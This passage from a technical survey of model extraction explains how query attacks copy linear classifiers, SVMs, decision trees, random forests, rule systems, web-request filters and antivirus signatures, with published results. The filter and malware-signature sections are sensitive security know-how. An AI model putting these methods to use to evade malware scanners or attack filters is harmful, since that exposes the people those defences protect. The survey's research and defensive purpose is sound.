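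The Lowd-Meek attack doesn't work with more than two classes, so Tramèr and colleagues used retraining to extract softmax models. They needed 26,000 queries on average for more than 99.9% agreement, compared with 260 when they had confidence scores. For small neural networks, 108,200 queries gave 99.16% agreement on test data, and querying uncertain points worked little better than querying random ones.

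### Features that are only on or off

Binary search requires features that can change gradually. In many spam filters, each feature records whether a particular word is present, so there are no intermediate values to test. Lowd and Meek proved that, for a linear classifier with such features, even deciding whether a given feature can change the class is NP-hard. For example, if all the other weights are whole numbers, a feature with a tiny weight changes the class only when some combination of the others adds up exactly to the threshold, so the attacker has to search for such a combination.

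Their spammer therefore aimed to get a particular spam message through with as few changed words as possible, rather than to recover the weights. The algorithm starts from a legitimate email that the filter accepts and moves it towards the spam message by undoing changes or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message never contains more than twice the minimum number of changes.

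Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half of the results were within 17% of the minimum. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack took 119,000 or 261,000 queries, depending on the filter. With only the 1,000 most common words, it took 10,000 or 25,000. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the algorithm never found a word that changed the class. Even 10,000 test emails are a lot to send for one message, but Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer who knew the field could succeed with far fewer.

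### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained to place its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. A linear SVM has the same form as the classifiers above, so the Lowd-Meek attack works on it unchanged. Standard SVMs don't produce probabilities, so an attacker usually sees only the predicted class.

An SVM can draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The predicted class depends on the sign of α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ) + b, where x₁ to xₙ are stored training examples, called support vectors, and the α values are their weights.

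The quadratic kernel is K(x, x′) = (x·x′ + 1)². Multiplying it out shows that, with two original features, the SVM is a linear classifier on five expanded features: x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. Tramèr and colleagues proposed running the Lowd-Meek attack on the expanded features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues objected that some combinations of expanded features correspond to no real input. If x₁ is 1, x₁² must also be 1, so the attacker can't vary x₁² while holding x₁ fixed.

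An attacker can get around this by searching for boundary points along lines in the original input space. Each point gives a linear equation in the five weights and the offset, and five points in general position determine a quadratic curve. The number of points needed rises quickly with the number of features, since 100 original features produce 5,150 expanded ones.

The radial-basis kernel, K(x, x′) = e^(−γ‖x − x′‖²), corresponds to infinitely many expanded features, so the attacker can't solve for their weights one by one. The model's decision function still has a finite number of parameters, but the attacker doesn't know how many support vectors there are, and each boundary point gives only a complicated nonlinear equation in those parameters. Exact recovery from predicted classes alone is therefore impractical, so attackers approximate the model instead.

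Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive retraining to approximate radial-basis SVMs with over 99% agreement after an average of 2,050 queries. They found the kernel parameter γ by trying different values. Chandrasekaran and colleagues improved the choice of queries. Their attacker generates many random points, uses the current copy to find the one closest to the decision boundary, sends only that point to the target, and retrains after each answer. They reported efficiency gains of 5 to 224 times.

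### Training examples inside kernel models

An attacker who sees a kernel model's numerical scores can solve for the training examples stored in it, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the 20 handwritten digits in a kernel logistic regression model. Each of their 5,000 queries returned ten scores, which gave them 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns. They also attacked a model that stored all 1,257 of its training images, assuming that it stored only ten. The recovered images looked like averages of the digits in each class, which reveal less about any one example.

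Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, extended the attack to SVMs, kernel regression and density estimators, which estimate how common different inputs are. They proved that, for a wide range of kernels, the answers to more than n(d + 2) random queries determine all the stored examples, where n is the number of examples the attacker allows for. For 500 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, that is about 1.5 million queries. They argue that a model with several outputs should need far fewer, because each query gives several equations.

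The theorem guarantees the right answer only if the optimisation finds the best possible fit, which it often doesn't. Barzilai and colleagues attacked kernel regression models trained on 500 such images, and counted an image as recovered if its reconstruction passed a similarity threshold from earlier work. They recovered 77% of the images from a model with the Laplace kernel, 62% with the radial-basis kernel and 24% with a cubic kernel. When the attack allowed for 700 examples instead of 500, the Laplace figure rose to 97%. For models trained on photographs of faces, they recovered under 4% of the images from SVMs, compared with 40% to 57% from kernel regression.

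The attacker in these experiments knew which kernel the model used and saw its numerical outputs. The attack solves equations built from those outputs, so it can't be used on an SVM that returns only a class.

### Encrypted predictions and explanations

Some services encrypt the whole calculation, so that the server never sees the customer's input and the customer never sees the model. Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko (2019), in *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models*, showed that this doesn't prevent extraction. They attacked an encrypted indoor positioning system based on support vector regression, which predicts numbers instead of classes. They obtained a highly accurate copy with 854 queries in about seven minutes, at an estimated cost of $0.09. The attack works because it needs only correct answers to its queries, which the service must give its customers even when the calculation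 is encrypted.

Explanations can reveal more about a model than scores do. A counterfactual explanation gives a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. For a linear classifier, this change moves the applicant to the nearest point on the decision boundary, and Otto and colleagues proved that a single counterfactual can reveal the whole boundary.

In the running example, the boundary point nearest to (1, 0) in straight-line distance is (0, 0.5). The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the difference between the two points, (1, −0.5), has the same direction as the weights. The total must be zero at (0, 0.5), so the offset is 0.25, and one explanation gives the same copy as the whole Lowd-Meek search.

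The result depends on how the service measures the size of a change. If it adds up the absolute changes in each feature, the nearest point on the boundary is (−0.25, 0), which differs from the original input only in the first feature. This shows that the first feature has the larger weight but doesn't reveal the other weight. Otto and colleagues proved that d + 1 explanations are enough in this case. Their proofs assume that the service always finds the smallest change and that every feature can take any value. For instance, a lender that never suggests a change of age would reveal less.

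### Hidden features and restricted inputs

All these attacks are harder if the attacker doesn't know which inputs the model uses. Suppose a lender adds a credit-bureau score, z, with weight v, to the details on an application form. If z is the same in every query, its contribution vz becomes part of the offset, b + vz, and the copy is correct only for applicants with that bureau score. If z varies without the attacker's knowledge, the attacker's equations are inconsistent.

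Hidden preprocessing hinders some extraction attacks more than others. Rescaling a feature does not hinder the attacker, who recovers a rescaled weight. One-hot encoding by the service defeats the Lowd-Meek attack, which has to change features gradually, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the encoding made no major difference to adaptive retraining. They expected features computed from text to be easy to work out as well, but didn't test any.

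Input restrictions hinder equation-solving less than they hinder boundary searches. If the service returns scores, the attacker needs only d + 1 independent inputs that the service accepts, and these can be whole numbers. If it returns only classes, a search along a feature that takes only whole numbers can locate the boundary only to the nearest unit. If two percentages must always add up to 100, no set of queries can determine each one's weight, but a copy can still match the model on every input the service allows.

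Some attackers can't choose their queries and have only past decisions to work from. Otto and colleagues showed how to calculate which other decisions follow from these, by checking whether all linear classifiers consistent with the past decisions agree on a new input. If a lender judges applicants by income alone and has rejected one with $40,000 and approved one with $50,000, it must also approve one with $60,000. The past decisions don't determine the answer for an applicant with $45,000.

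## Decision trees and tree ensembles

A decision tree puts each input through a series of tests on single features, such as whether income is above $40,000. Each result decides which test comes next, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with a range of values for each numeric feature and a set of values for each categorical one. The boxes don't overlap, and together they cover every possible input. To copy a tree, an attacker has to find the edges of every box and the answer inside it.

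Equation-solving fails on trees because every input in a leaf's box gets the same answer and the same confidence score. The score depends on how well the leaf's answer fitted the training records that ended up there. An attacker can therefore query many points in one box without learning where it ends.

### The path-finding algorithm

Tramèr and colleagues made use of these constant scores. BigML reported scores to five decimal places, so two leaves seldom had both the same class and the same score in some trees, and the pair could serve as an identifier for the leaf. Their path-finding algorithm starts from a random input and works as follows:

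1. Query the input and note the leaf's identifier. If the attacker has already explored that leaf, go to the next input in the queue.
2. Vary each numeric feature while holding the others fixed, and use binary search to find the values at which the identifier changes.
3. Try every value of each categorical feature.
4. Record the ranges and values that keep the input in the same leaf, which are the edges of its box. Add to the queue one input for each other leaf that turned up.
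5. Repeat until the queue is empty.

The paper illustrates this with a small tree that has two features, size (from 0 to 100) and colour.

| Leaf | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or less | Red, blue or green |
| 2 | Over 40, up to 60 | Red |
| 3 | Over 40, up to 60 | Blue |
| 4 | Over 40, up to 60 | Green |
| 5 | Over 60 | Red, blue or green |
| 6 | Any | Yellow or orange |

Suppose the first input is red with size 50, which reaches leaf 2. Changing the size to 0 leads to leaf 1, and changing it to 100 leads to leaf 5, so there is a threshold on each side of 50. To find the lower one, the attacker queries sizes 25 and 37.5 (both leaf 1), 43.75 and 40.63 (both leaf 2), and 39.06 and 39.84 (both leaf 1). The threshold is therefore between 39.84 and 40.63.

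Each query halves the interval, so locating one threshold to within 1 on a scale of 0 to 100 takes about seven queries (100/2⁷ ≈ 0.78). In this example, the original input is at the midpoint and counts as the first query. Locating the threshold to within 0.001 would take 17.

The attacker then returns to size 50 and tries the other colours. Blue leads to leaf 3, green to leaf 4, and yellow and orange to leaf 6. This completes the box for leaf 2 and provides an input for each of the other five leaves, which the attacker explores in the same way. For a yellow input, sizes 0 and 100 both lead to leaf 6. The attacker can conclude that size makes no difference for yellow inputs, because a line along one feature can't leave a box and re-enter it.

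Tramèr and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds every leaf if each leaf has a unique identifier and no box is narrower than the precision of the search. But it finds the same thresholds repeatedly, because it searches along every feature from every leaf. Each search can cross nearly as many thresholds as there are leaves, so in the worst case the number of queries grows with the square of the number of leaves.

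### Results on BigML

Tramèr and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight trees that BigML's users had trained and made public. They also tested a faster version that relied on BigML accepting inputs with some features left blank. When a path reached a test on a blank feature, BigML stopped there and returned that node's prediction and score, along with the name of the feature. An attacker could send a blank input to learn which feature the first test used, then find the test's threshold and work down the tree layer by layer.

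| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries without blanks | Agreement | Queries with blanks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Bitcoin Price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100% | 7,390 | 100% |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 21,808 | 99.70% |
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |

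The agreement figures are for realistic test data. The researchers ran most of these attacks on downloaded copies of the trees, using only the information that BigML's live service would have returned. But they extracted the German Credit tree, which predicts loan risk, from the live service, in about 17 minutes without blanks and 11 minutes with them.

The IRS tree, which predicts a US state from tax records, was the most expensive to copy. At half a second per query, the attack's 101,057 queries would take 14 hours, and the version that leaves some inputs blank would take about four. BigML's basic charge was $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription, so the longer attack would have cost between $10 and $505 unless the model's owner charged more.

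In the Steak Survey tree, which predicts how people like their steak cooked, some leaves share identifiers. If both ends of a search return the same identifier, the attacker assumes that there is no threshold between them and misses any leaves that lie there. The algorithm stopped after 3,652 queries because it had nothing left to search, although much of the tree was unexplored. Queries with blank features solved this problem because they showed the attacker that a node tested a feature even when the leaves below it looked alike.

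The copy of the spam tree agreed with its target on 100.00% of uniformly random inputs but on only 87.20% of real emails. The leaves it missed must have covered a tiny part of the input space that contained many real emails.

### Trees that return only a prediction

Path-finding works much less well when a service returns no scores. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) trained ten trees on BigML and ran the 2016 attack on them without scores or blank features, for up to an hour per run. Without scores, the attack can identify a leaf only by its class label, so a two-class tree has only two identifiers however many leaves it has. The copies of the seven two-class trees agreed with their targets on 54% to 89% of inputs. The lowest figure, barely better than guessing, was for a diabetes tree with 126 leaves.

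Regression trees suit the attack better because each leaf usually predicts a different number, so the prediction identifies the leaf without a score. Sander and colleagues copied a regression tree with 158 leaves perfectly, using 28,088 queries. The attack on another tree, with 235 leaves and 144 features, ran out of time and produced a useless copy.

An attacker who sees only the predicted classes can instead use active learning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a method that starts with a rough copy of the tree and a large pool of possible inputs. For each input, the attacker looks for the tree that best fits the answers collected so far while putting that input in a different class than the current copy does. If this tree fits about as well as the current copy, the attacker queries the model with the input. Otherwise, the attacker usually skips it.

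Attacks on decision trees can produce a very good copy, but they can take many queries. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) compares attacks on trees that predict income from the Adult dataset. It lists 18,323 queries for path-finding and 244,188 for active learning, both with complete agreement between the copy and the original. The paper's own attack reached 93.7% agreement with 1,000 queries. It used explanations of which features most influenced each answer, and changed those features to choose the next query.

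### Reconstructing a tree from counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that the model assigns to a different class, so it shows where the decision boundary lies. One counterfactual can be enough to copy a linear classifier, but a tree's boundary has many separate pieces, and one counterfactual reveals only the nearest. Each piece lies at a fixed value of a single feature, so the attacker learns which feature the tree tests and at what threshold without a binary search.

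Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, used this to build an attack that recovers a tree's classes exactly. It assumes that the attacker can name any region of the input space and get the nearest counterfactual within it, or learn that there is none. The attack has four steps:

1. Take a region, starting with the whole input space, and query its centre.
2. Ask for the nearest input in the region that has a different class.
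3. If there is one, split the region at the new value of each feature that changed, and put the pieces on a list.
4. If there isn't, record that the whole region has one class. Then take the next region from the list, and stop when the list is empty.

Suppose a lender scores income and debt from 0 to 100. Its decision tree rejects anyone with debt above 70. It approves the remaining applicants if their income is above 60 and refers them to a loan officer otherwise. The attacker first queries the centre, with income 50 and debt 50, and gets "refer". The nearest input with a different answer has an income just above 60, so the attacker splits the space at 60. In each half, the next query finds the debt threshold at 70. One query in each of the four resulting regions then confirms that the region has a single class, for a total of seven queries.

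The attacker can also stop early and still have a usable tree, because after each split the attack provisionally assigns the query's class to one piece and the counterfactual's class to the other.

### Competitive analysis

An attacker who already knew this tree and only wanted to prove it correct could have done so with five queries instead of seven. The first, at income 50 and debt 65, would show that the nearest different answer is at debt 70. The second would confirm that everyone with debt above 70 is rejected, the third would find the income threshold for debts below 70, and the last two would confirm the remaining boxes.

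Competitive analysis compares an algorithm that learns about a problem as it runs with the best algorithm that knows everything in advance. Khouna and colleagues borrowed it from research on exploration, such as a robot mapping an unfamiliar building. For an extraction attack, the competitive ratio is the largest possible ratio between the number of queries the attack makes and the number the fully informed algorithm needs. For trees like the lender's, with one threshold on each of two features, the ratio is 7/5. Khouna and colleagues proved that no attack that keeps splitting regions in this way can guarantee a lower ratio, wherever it places its queries.

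For larger trees, the worst case depends on how the thresholds are spread across features. If feature i has sᵢ thresholds, the formula in the paper simplifies to 2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(sₘ + 1) − 1 queries. With n thresholds in total, an attacker who knows the tree may need only 2n + 1. A tree with 20 thresholds gives these figures:

| Features tested | Thresholds per feature | Worst-case queries | Queries if the tree is known | Ratio |
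|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 41 | 41 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 241 | 41 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 2,591 | 41 | 63 |
| 10 | 2 | 118,097 | 41 | 2,880 |

The number rises so quickly because a split can leave the same thresholds to be found again on both sides, as happened with the lender's debt threshold. The worst case requires a tree in which the attacker always finds the least useful thresholds first, so most trained trees should need far fewer queries. Some trees always require many queries. If the classes form a chessboard pattern, for example, even an attacker who knows the tree has to check each square.

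### Do ensembles resist extraction?

Deployed models are often ensembles, which combine many trees. A random forest trains its trees on different random samples of the data and takes a vote or an average. Boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones and adds up their outputs. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ensembles such as random forests would resist extraction better than single trees, and that attackers would get only coarse approximations, but they did not test this. Sander and colleagues note that people still commonly see ensembles as a defence.

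There is good reason to expect tree ensembles to have some resistance to extraction. Ten trees that each make one test, all on different features, have only 20 leaves in total, but together they divide the input space into 1,024 boxes. An attacker sees only the combined answer, and if two boxes have the same average score, that score doesn't identify the box.

Khouna and colleagues made exact copies of random forests with up to 100 trees. They trained the forests on ProPublica's COMPAS records and averaged the results over five runs.

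| Trees in the forest | Total nodes | Queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

The researchers compared this attack with two earlier ones, which train an imitation on the target's answers and counterfactuals. With 3,000 queries, the imitations agreed with the forests on 98% to 100% of inputs. The new attack made a provably exact copy with between one-fortieth and one-twentieth as many queries. The researchers had fixed the number 3,000 in advance, so the earlier attacks may have needed fewer queries to make a good copy.

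The data had only five features, three of them yes-or-no and the other two with a limited set of ordered values, so the forests' thousands of nodes had to reuse the same few thresholds, which made them easier to extract. Across the forests tested, the number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so a forest with ten times as many nodes took about 2.4 times as many queries. This growth rate comes from the COMPAS data alone and may not hold for a forest that uses dozens of continuous features. On single trees, Khouna and colleagues' method usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding, but the advantage was smaller for large trees trained on the two data sets with the most features.

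The exact attack also depends on the service always finding the nearest counterfactual. For a forest, this means solving a difficult optimisation problem for every query. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that use explanations, point out that a count of queries can hide how much work the server does. If a service used a faster, approximate method instead, the changed values might not be thresholds, and a failed search would no longer prove that a region has only one class. The two imitation attacks don't need the nearest counterfactual. They usually produced better copies from approximate counterfactuals than from exact ones, and the approximate ones were more varied.

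The theory behind the exact attack also covers boosted trees, because a sum of trees is still constant within boxes, but Khouna and colleagues tested only single trees and random forests. Oksuz and colleagues list an attack by Kuppa and Le-Khac on security models, including boosted trees. Kuppa and Le-Khac's copies were approximate, but they were better with counterfactuals than with predictions alone.

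The 2016 conjecture is therefore wrong for at least some forests when the service provides counterfactuals. It is still plausible for services that return only classes or scores, which was the setting Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended their active learning method to random forests, but the method can't prove that the copy it trains is exact.

### Same function, different trees

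An exact copy in this sense gives the same class as the target for every input, but it needn't contain the same trees. Khouna and colleagues copied a forest of 100 trees as a single tree, which didn't reveal how many trees the forest had or what any of them looked like. The copy of the lender's tree also differs from the original. It has four boxes instead of three because it divides the rejected applicants at an income of 60, although income doesn't affect their classification.

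Path-finding recovers the box for each leaf, but not every test on the path to it. If a path first tests whether size is above 20 and later whether it is above 40, the box's edge is at 40 and the attacker misses the test at 20. Wang and colleagues recovered such repeated tests by disturbing the hardware. They argue that this is worthwhile because repeated tests show how important a feature is and can hint at how the training data were distributed. On BigML, queries that left features blank also revealed part of the tree's structure, such as which feature it tested first.

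The counterfactual attack also misses differences in confidence. If two neighbouring leaves both predict "approve", one with 95% confidence and the other with 60%, no counterfactual will reveal the threshold between them, because crossing it doesn't change the class. Path-finding would find that threshold if the service returned confidence scores.

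## Hand-written rules, filters and scorecards

A bank's staff might write a rule that holds any transfer above $5,000 to a payee the customer added in the past week. A decision tree trained on records of past fraud could contain the same two tests and give the same answer for every transfer. Extraction therefore works on rule systems even though nothing in them was learned from data. OWASP counts such systems as AI.

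An attacker can copy a rule system by training a model on its answers or by working out the rules. Training a model requires less knowledge of the target, but the model tends to miss rules that seldom apply. If the bank's rule holds one transfer in 10,000, a training set of 20,000 ordinary transfers will contain about two held ones, which is too few to show where the limits of $5,000 and one week lie. An attacker who works out the rule knows both limits and can predict whether a transfer of $5,001 will be held.

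Queries can't reveal a rule that never affects an answer, just as they can't reveal redundant tests in a decision tree. If the bank also has a rule that holds transfers above $8,000 to payees added the same day, queries won't reveal it, because the first rule already covers all of these transfers.

### Learning rules by asking questions

Learning theorists studied the recovery of rules long before anyone treated it as an attack. Expert systems apply rules taken from a human specialist, and in *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) asked how a program could learn such rules by questioning the specialist. In model extraction, the attacker questions the finished rule system instead.

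Angluin's learner has to identify an unknown set, such as the set of transfers that the bank holds. It knows which sets are possible, and succeeds only if it names exactly the right one, which amounts to functional equivalence. This is called exact learning. The learner mainly uses two kinds of question:

- In a membership query, it submits one input and learns whether that input belongs to the set.
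- In an equivalence query, it submits a complete guess at the set and learns whether the guess is right. If it is wrong, the learner also receives a counterexample, an input on which the guess and the truth disagree.

A membership query is an ordinary label-only query. Equivalence queries are harder to make, because a bank will not check an attacker's copy of its rules and point out a mistake.

### What one flagged case is worth

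Suppose a payment has ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the payee is new and whether the card is foreign. A fraud rule flags the payment only if certain attributes have specific values, and the other attributes don't affect the result. Logicians call this kind of rule a conjunction.

An attacker who has one flagged payment can recover the rule with ten queries. Each query changes a different attribute and leaves the other nine at their original values. If the bank still flags the payment, the rule does not use that attribute; otherwise, the rule requires the original value.

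An attacker who doesn't already have a flagged payment has to find one first. If the rule tests all ten attributes, it flags only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Each unflagged payment rules out only itself, so the attacker may have to try 1,023 combinations to identify the flagged one. With 40 attributes there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and trying them all at 1,000 queries per second would take about 35 years. Angluin proved that no strategy for choosing membership queries avoids this worst case.

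The difficulty depends on how many attributes the rule tests, not how many the bank records. The following figures assume a system that records 40 attributes and an attacker who tries random combinations.

| Attributes the rule tests | Share of combinations flagged | Average tries to find a flagged case | Further queries to recover the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 8 | 40 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 40 |
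| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 40 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 40 |

Secrecy therefore protects a very specific rule well until an attacker obtains one case that the rule flagged, and hardly at all afterwards. Such cases are often easy to get. Any customer whose bank has declined a payment has one, as does anyone who has seen a blocked email.

Real systems have many rules, and one rule can hide the effect of another. Suppose a bank flags payments to a new payee from a new device, and also flags large payments at night. If the attacker starts with a payment that meets both rules, changing any one attribute still leaves one rule met, so none of the four attributes seems to matter. The attacker can get around this by keeping each change that leaves the payment flagged. They switch to an old payee, then to an old device, and the payment is still flagged. Now either reducing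 the amount or moving the payment to daytime clears the flag, so the attacker has found the rule about large payments at night.

To find the other rule, the attacker needs a flagged payment that the first rule doesn't explain, and an equivalence query would provide one. Angluin proved that this method recovers any set of m rules over n attributes with at most m × n membership queries and m + 1 equivalence queries, provided that a "yes" can only count towards a flag. For 20 rules and 40 attributes, that is at most 800 membership queries and 21 equivalence queries.

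### The L* algorithm

Web filters often search text for patterns that programmers have written as regular expressions, a notation for describing sets of strings. A finite automaton can do the same job by reading the text one character at a time and moving between a fixed number of states. The state it ends in determines whether it allows or blocks the text.

Suppose a filter blocks any text that contains two hyphens in a row, which start a comment in the database language SQL. It needs three states, one for when the last character was not a hyphen, one for when it was, and one for when a double hyphen has already occurred. Below, x stands for any character other than a hyphen.

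Angluin published the L* algorithm for learning automata in 1987. L* can't see the states, so it tells them apart by how the filter treats what comes next. If adding the same ending to two pieces of text makes the filter block one and allow the other, the two pieces must have led to different states. On this filter, L* proceeds as follows:

1. It queries the empty text, a single hyphen and a single x. The filter allows all three, so L* proposes an automaton with one state that allows everything.
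2. The equivalence query returns a counterexample, the double hyphen, which the filter blocks.
3. In a later refinement by Rivest and Schapire, L* extracts from the counterexample an ending that separates two states, in this case a single hyphen. It now queries each piece of text both as it stands and with a hyphen added.
4. Each new pair of answers indicates a new state. L* extends the text that led there by every possible character, and continues until no new pair of answers appears.

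| Text so far | As it stands | With a hyphen added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Allowed | Allowed | 1 |
| `-` | Allowed | Blocked | 2 |
| `--` | Blocked | Blocked | 3 |
| `x` | Allowed | Allowed | 1 |
| `-x` | Allowed | Allowed | 1 |
| `---` | Blocked | Blocked | 3 |
| `--x` | Blocked | Blocked | 3 |

The table also shows where each character leads. After one hyphen, for example, an x takes the automaton back to state 1. A final equivalence query confirms that the copy is exact, after 11 different membership queries and two equivalence queries.

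Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so L* never needs more equivalence queries than the filter has states. But L* depends heavily on these counterexamples. A filter that blocks a single secret string of 40 zeros and ones has only 42 states, yet finding the string with membership queries alone can take about a trillion attempts. L* copies such a filter quickly only because an equivalence query returns the string as a counterexample.

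### Testing in place of the equivalence query

An attacker can replace the equivalence query with tests, sending a batch of inputs to the target and comparing its answers with the copy's. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, the attacker accepts the copy. Angluin suggested this for human specialists, who can't be relied on to judge a complete set of rules correctly.

A copy can pass the tests without being exact. If it disagrees with the target on 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 299 random tests is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An attacker who tests several successive copies needs longer tests to keep the total risk of accepting such a copy below 5%. For example, the attacker can allow a risk of 2.5% for the first copy, 1.25% for the second and so on. The first test then takes 368 inputs, and each later test takes about 69 more than the one before. The resulting copy is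 "probably approximately correct", meaning that it probably disagrees with the target on only a small share of inputs.

That share, like any fidelity figure, depends on where the test inputs come from, and tests easily miss rare rules. If the copy lacks a rule that applies to one input in a million, it has a 99.97% chance of passing 299 tests.

### Experiments on web filters

*Back in Black* (Argyros, Stais and colleagues, 2016) measured these costs on 15 regular expressions from ModSecurity and PHPIDS, two systems that screen web requests for attacks. The corresponding automata had 7 to 179 states and used an alphabet of 92 characters.

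L* needed many queries because it tries every character from every state, so the researchers developed a symbolic version that groups together characters with the same effect, such as "anything except a hyphen". This version needed about 15 times fewer queries on average, with a range of 2.5 to 35 times.

Both versions had a perfect equivalence query in these runs because the researchers could compare the copy with the real rules. To imitate an auditor who doesn't have the rules, they repeated the experiment with tests based on a list of known attack patterns. Whenever the copy would allow an attack string, the algorithm sent that string to the filter. If the filter blocked it, the copy was wrong and learning continued.

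| States in the filter | L*, perfect check | Symbolic version, perfect check | Symbolic version, tests only | States recovered with tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4,389 | 118 | 81 | 100% |
| 52 | 193,109 | 37,020 | 4,301 | 81% |
| 135 | 1,077,315 | 433,177 | 100,522 | 93% |
| 164 | 2,417,741 | 118,611 | 45,973 | 91% |
| 179 | 770,237 | 80,283 | 428 | 9% |

The middle three columns count membership queries. With tests only, the algorithm recovered 90% of the states on average. The average was about 96% for 14 of the filters, but on the other one, which has 179 states, the algorithm stopped after 428 queries with only 16 states because the attack patterns never led it to the rest. An auditor could not have told from the answers that 91% of the states were missing.

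The share of states recovered can understate the copy's fidelity, because the missing states may matter only for rare inputs. The copy would then still agree with the filter on nearly all ordinary traffic. Argyros and colleagues also warn that their method won't find a hidden "magic string" that changes a program's behaviour, since finding one can take exponentially many queries. A fraud rule that tests 40 attributes presents the same obstacle.

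They also copied sanitizers, which rewrite dangerous text instead of blocking it. A sanitizer reveals more per query than a filter because it returns a whole string instead of a yes or no. Their targets included the sanitizers used by Twitter, Facebook and Microsoft's Outlook email service, whose code was not public. The copies showed that Twitter's and Facebook's sanitizers worked like a standard PHP function, while Outlook's differed from the one in Microsoft's own security library. Lathouwers, Everts and Huisman (2020), in *Verifying Sanitizer Correctness through Black-Box Learning*, check sanitizers for errors by comparing such copies with a model of what the sanitizer should do.

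These results don't carry over directly to network firewalls, which decide whether to let a packet of data through by testing its address, port and similar features. A typical firewall rule covers a range of each feature, much like a leaf in a decision tree, so threshold searches should work on it. But the sender sees only whether a reply arrives, and silence may just mean that no program was listening. Intrusion detection systems can be even harder to copy, because they usually send their alarms only to the defender.

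### Experiments on antivirus signatures

Antivirus scanners are unusually exposed to extraction because anyone can install one and scan as many files as they like on their own computer. Attackers can also use any known malicious program as an example of a file that the scanner flags. Many scanners recognise such a program by a signature, a set of fragments that must all appear in the file, so a signature is another conjunction.

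Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, recovered signatures from three commercial scanners. They made part of a malicious program unreadable to the scanner and checked whether the scanner still detected the program. If it didn't, the hidden part contained a piece of the signature. By repeatedly halving the hidden part, they could find a signature of k statements in a program of n statements using on the order of k × log n scans. Finding five statements among 1,000 would take roughly 50 scans, compared with 1,000 scans when changing one statement at a time.

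The researchers reported results for four programs on each of the three scanners. In seven of the 12 cases, they identified a signature that made up between 3% and 41% of the program. In the other five, the signature seemed to cover the entire program, so the method couldn't single out any statements. The recovered signatures were also confirmed by accident when the antivirus software on one author's computer quarantined the draft of the paper that contained them.

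*Malware Pattern Scanning Schemes Secure Against Black-box Analysis* (Filiol, 2006) tested a wider range of commercial scanners and found that most failed to prevent this kind of analysis. It proposed a scanning scheme with a random element, which copiers could defeat only by pooling their results.

In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) used 9,969 malicious files to study four commercial scanners and ClamAV, an open-source scanner. They changed parts of each file to find the bytes that triggered detection, then combined the results for all files that the scanner gave the same name. Because ClamAV's signatures are public, they could compare the signatures they derived for it with the real ones. About half matched almost perfectly, and three-quarters differed by at most 4%. This comparison left out signatures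 based on hash sums, which are short fingerprints of a whole file or a section of it.

On average across the five scanners, 38% of the derived signatures were byte patterns and 54% were hash sums, while the method failed to recover the remaining 8%. Byte patterns made up 92% of the signatures for one commercial product but 13% for another, for which a quarter of the signatures remained unknown. A recovered hash sum is less informative than a byte pattern because it shows which bytes the scanner checks but matches only files in which those bytes are identical.

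How much of a signature an attack recovers depends on the available examples. ClamAV's signature for a virus called Virut accepts any of five values at a certain position. Wressnegger and colleagues nearly recovered the signature, but found only three of these values because their files contained no examples of the other two.

An attacker can instead train an imitation. In the master's thesis *DAMANI*, Filippi (2026) trained neural networks on the verdicts of Microsoft Defender, ClamAV and Avast. The networks agreed with the scanners on 93% to 95% of about 43,000 test files. They also gave the same wrong verdict on 84% to 89% of the files that the scanners had misclassified, so they had learned some of the scanners' mistakes.

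But nearly all of those mistakes were false alarms. Only 18 were malicious files that a scanner had missed, and the copies matched the scanner on 14 of them. Eighteen files are too few to show whether such copies can predict what a scanner will miss.

Filippi then used the copies to find the bytes that influenced their decisions most. For ClamAV, these were on average 82% to 89% similar to the closest real signature, depending on the type of malware. This measure tends to produce high scores, because it uses the best partial match in a large database. Filippi also couldn't confirm the patterns on the scanners themselves, which gave unreliable verdicts on modified files. The 2004 and 2017 methods depend on reliable verdicts on modified files, so they may work less well on some current products.

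### Scorecards and price calculators

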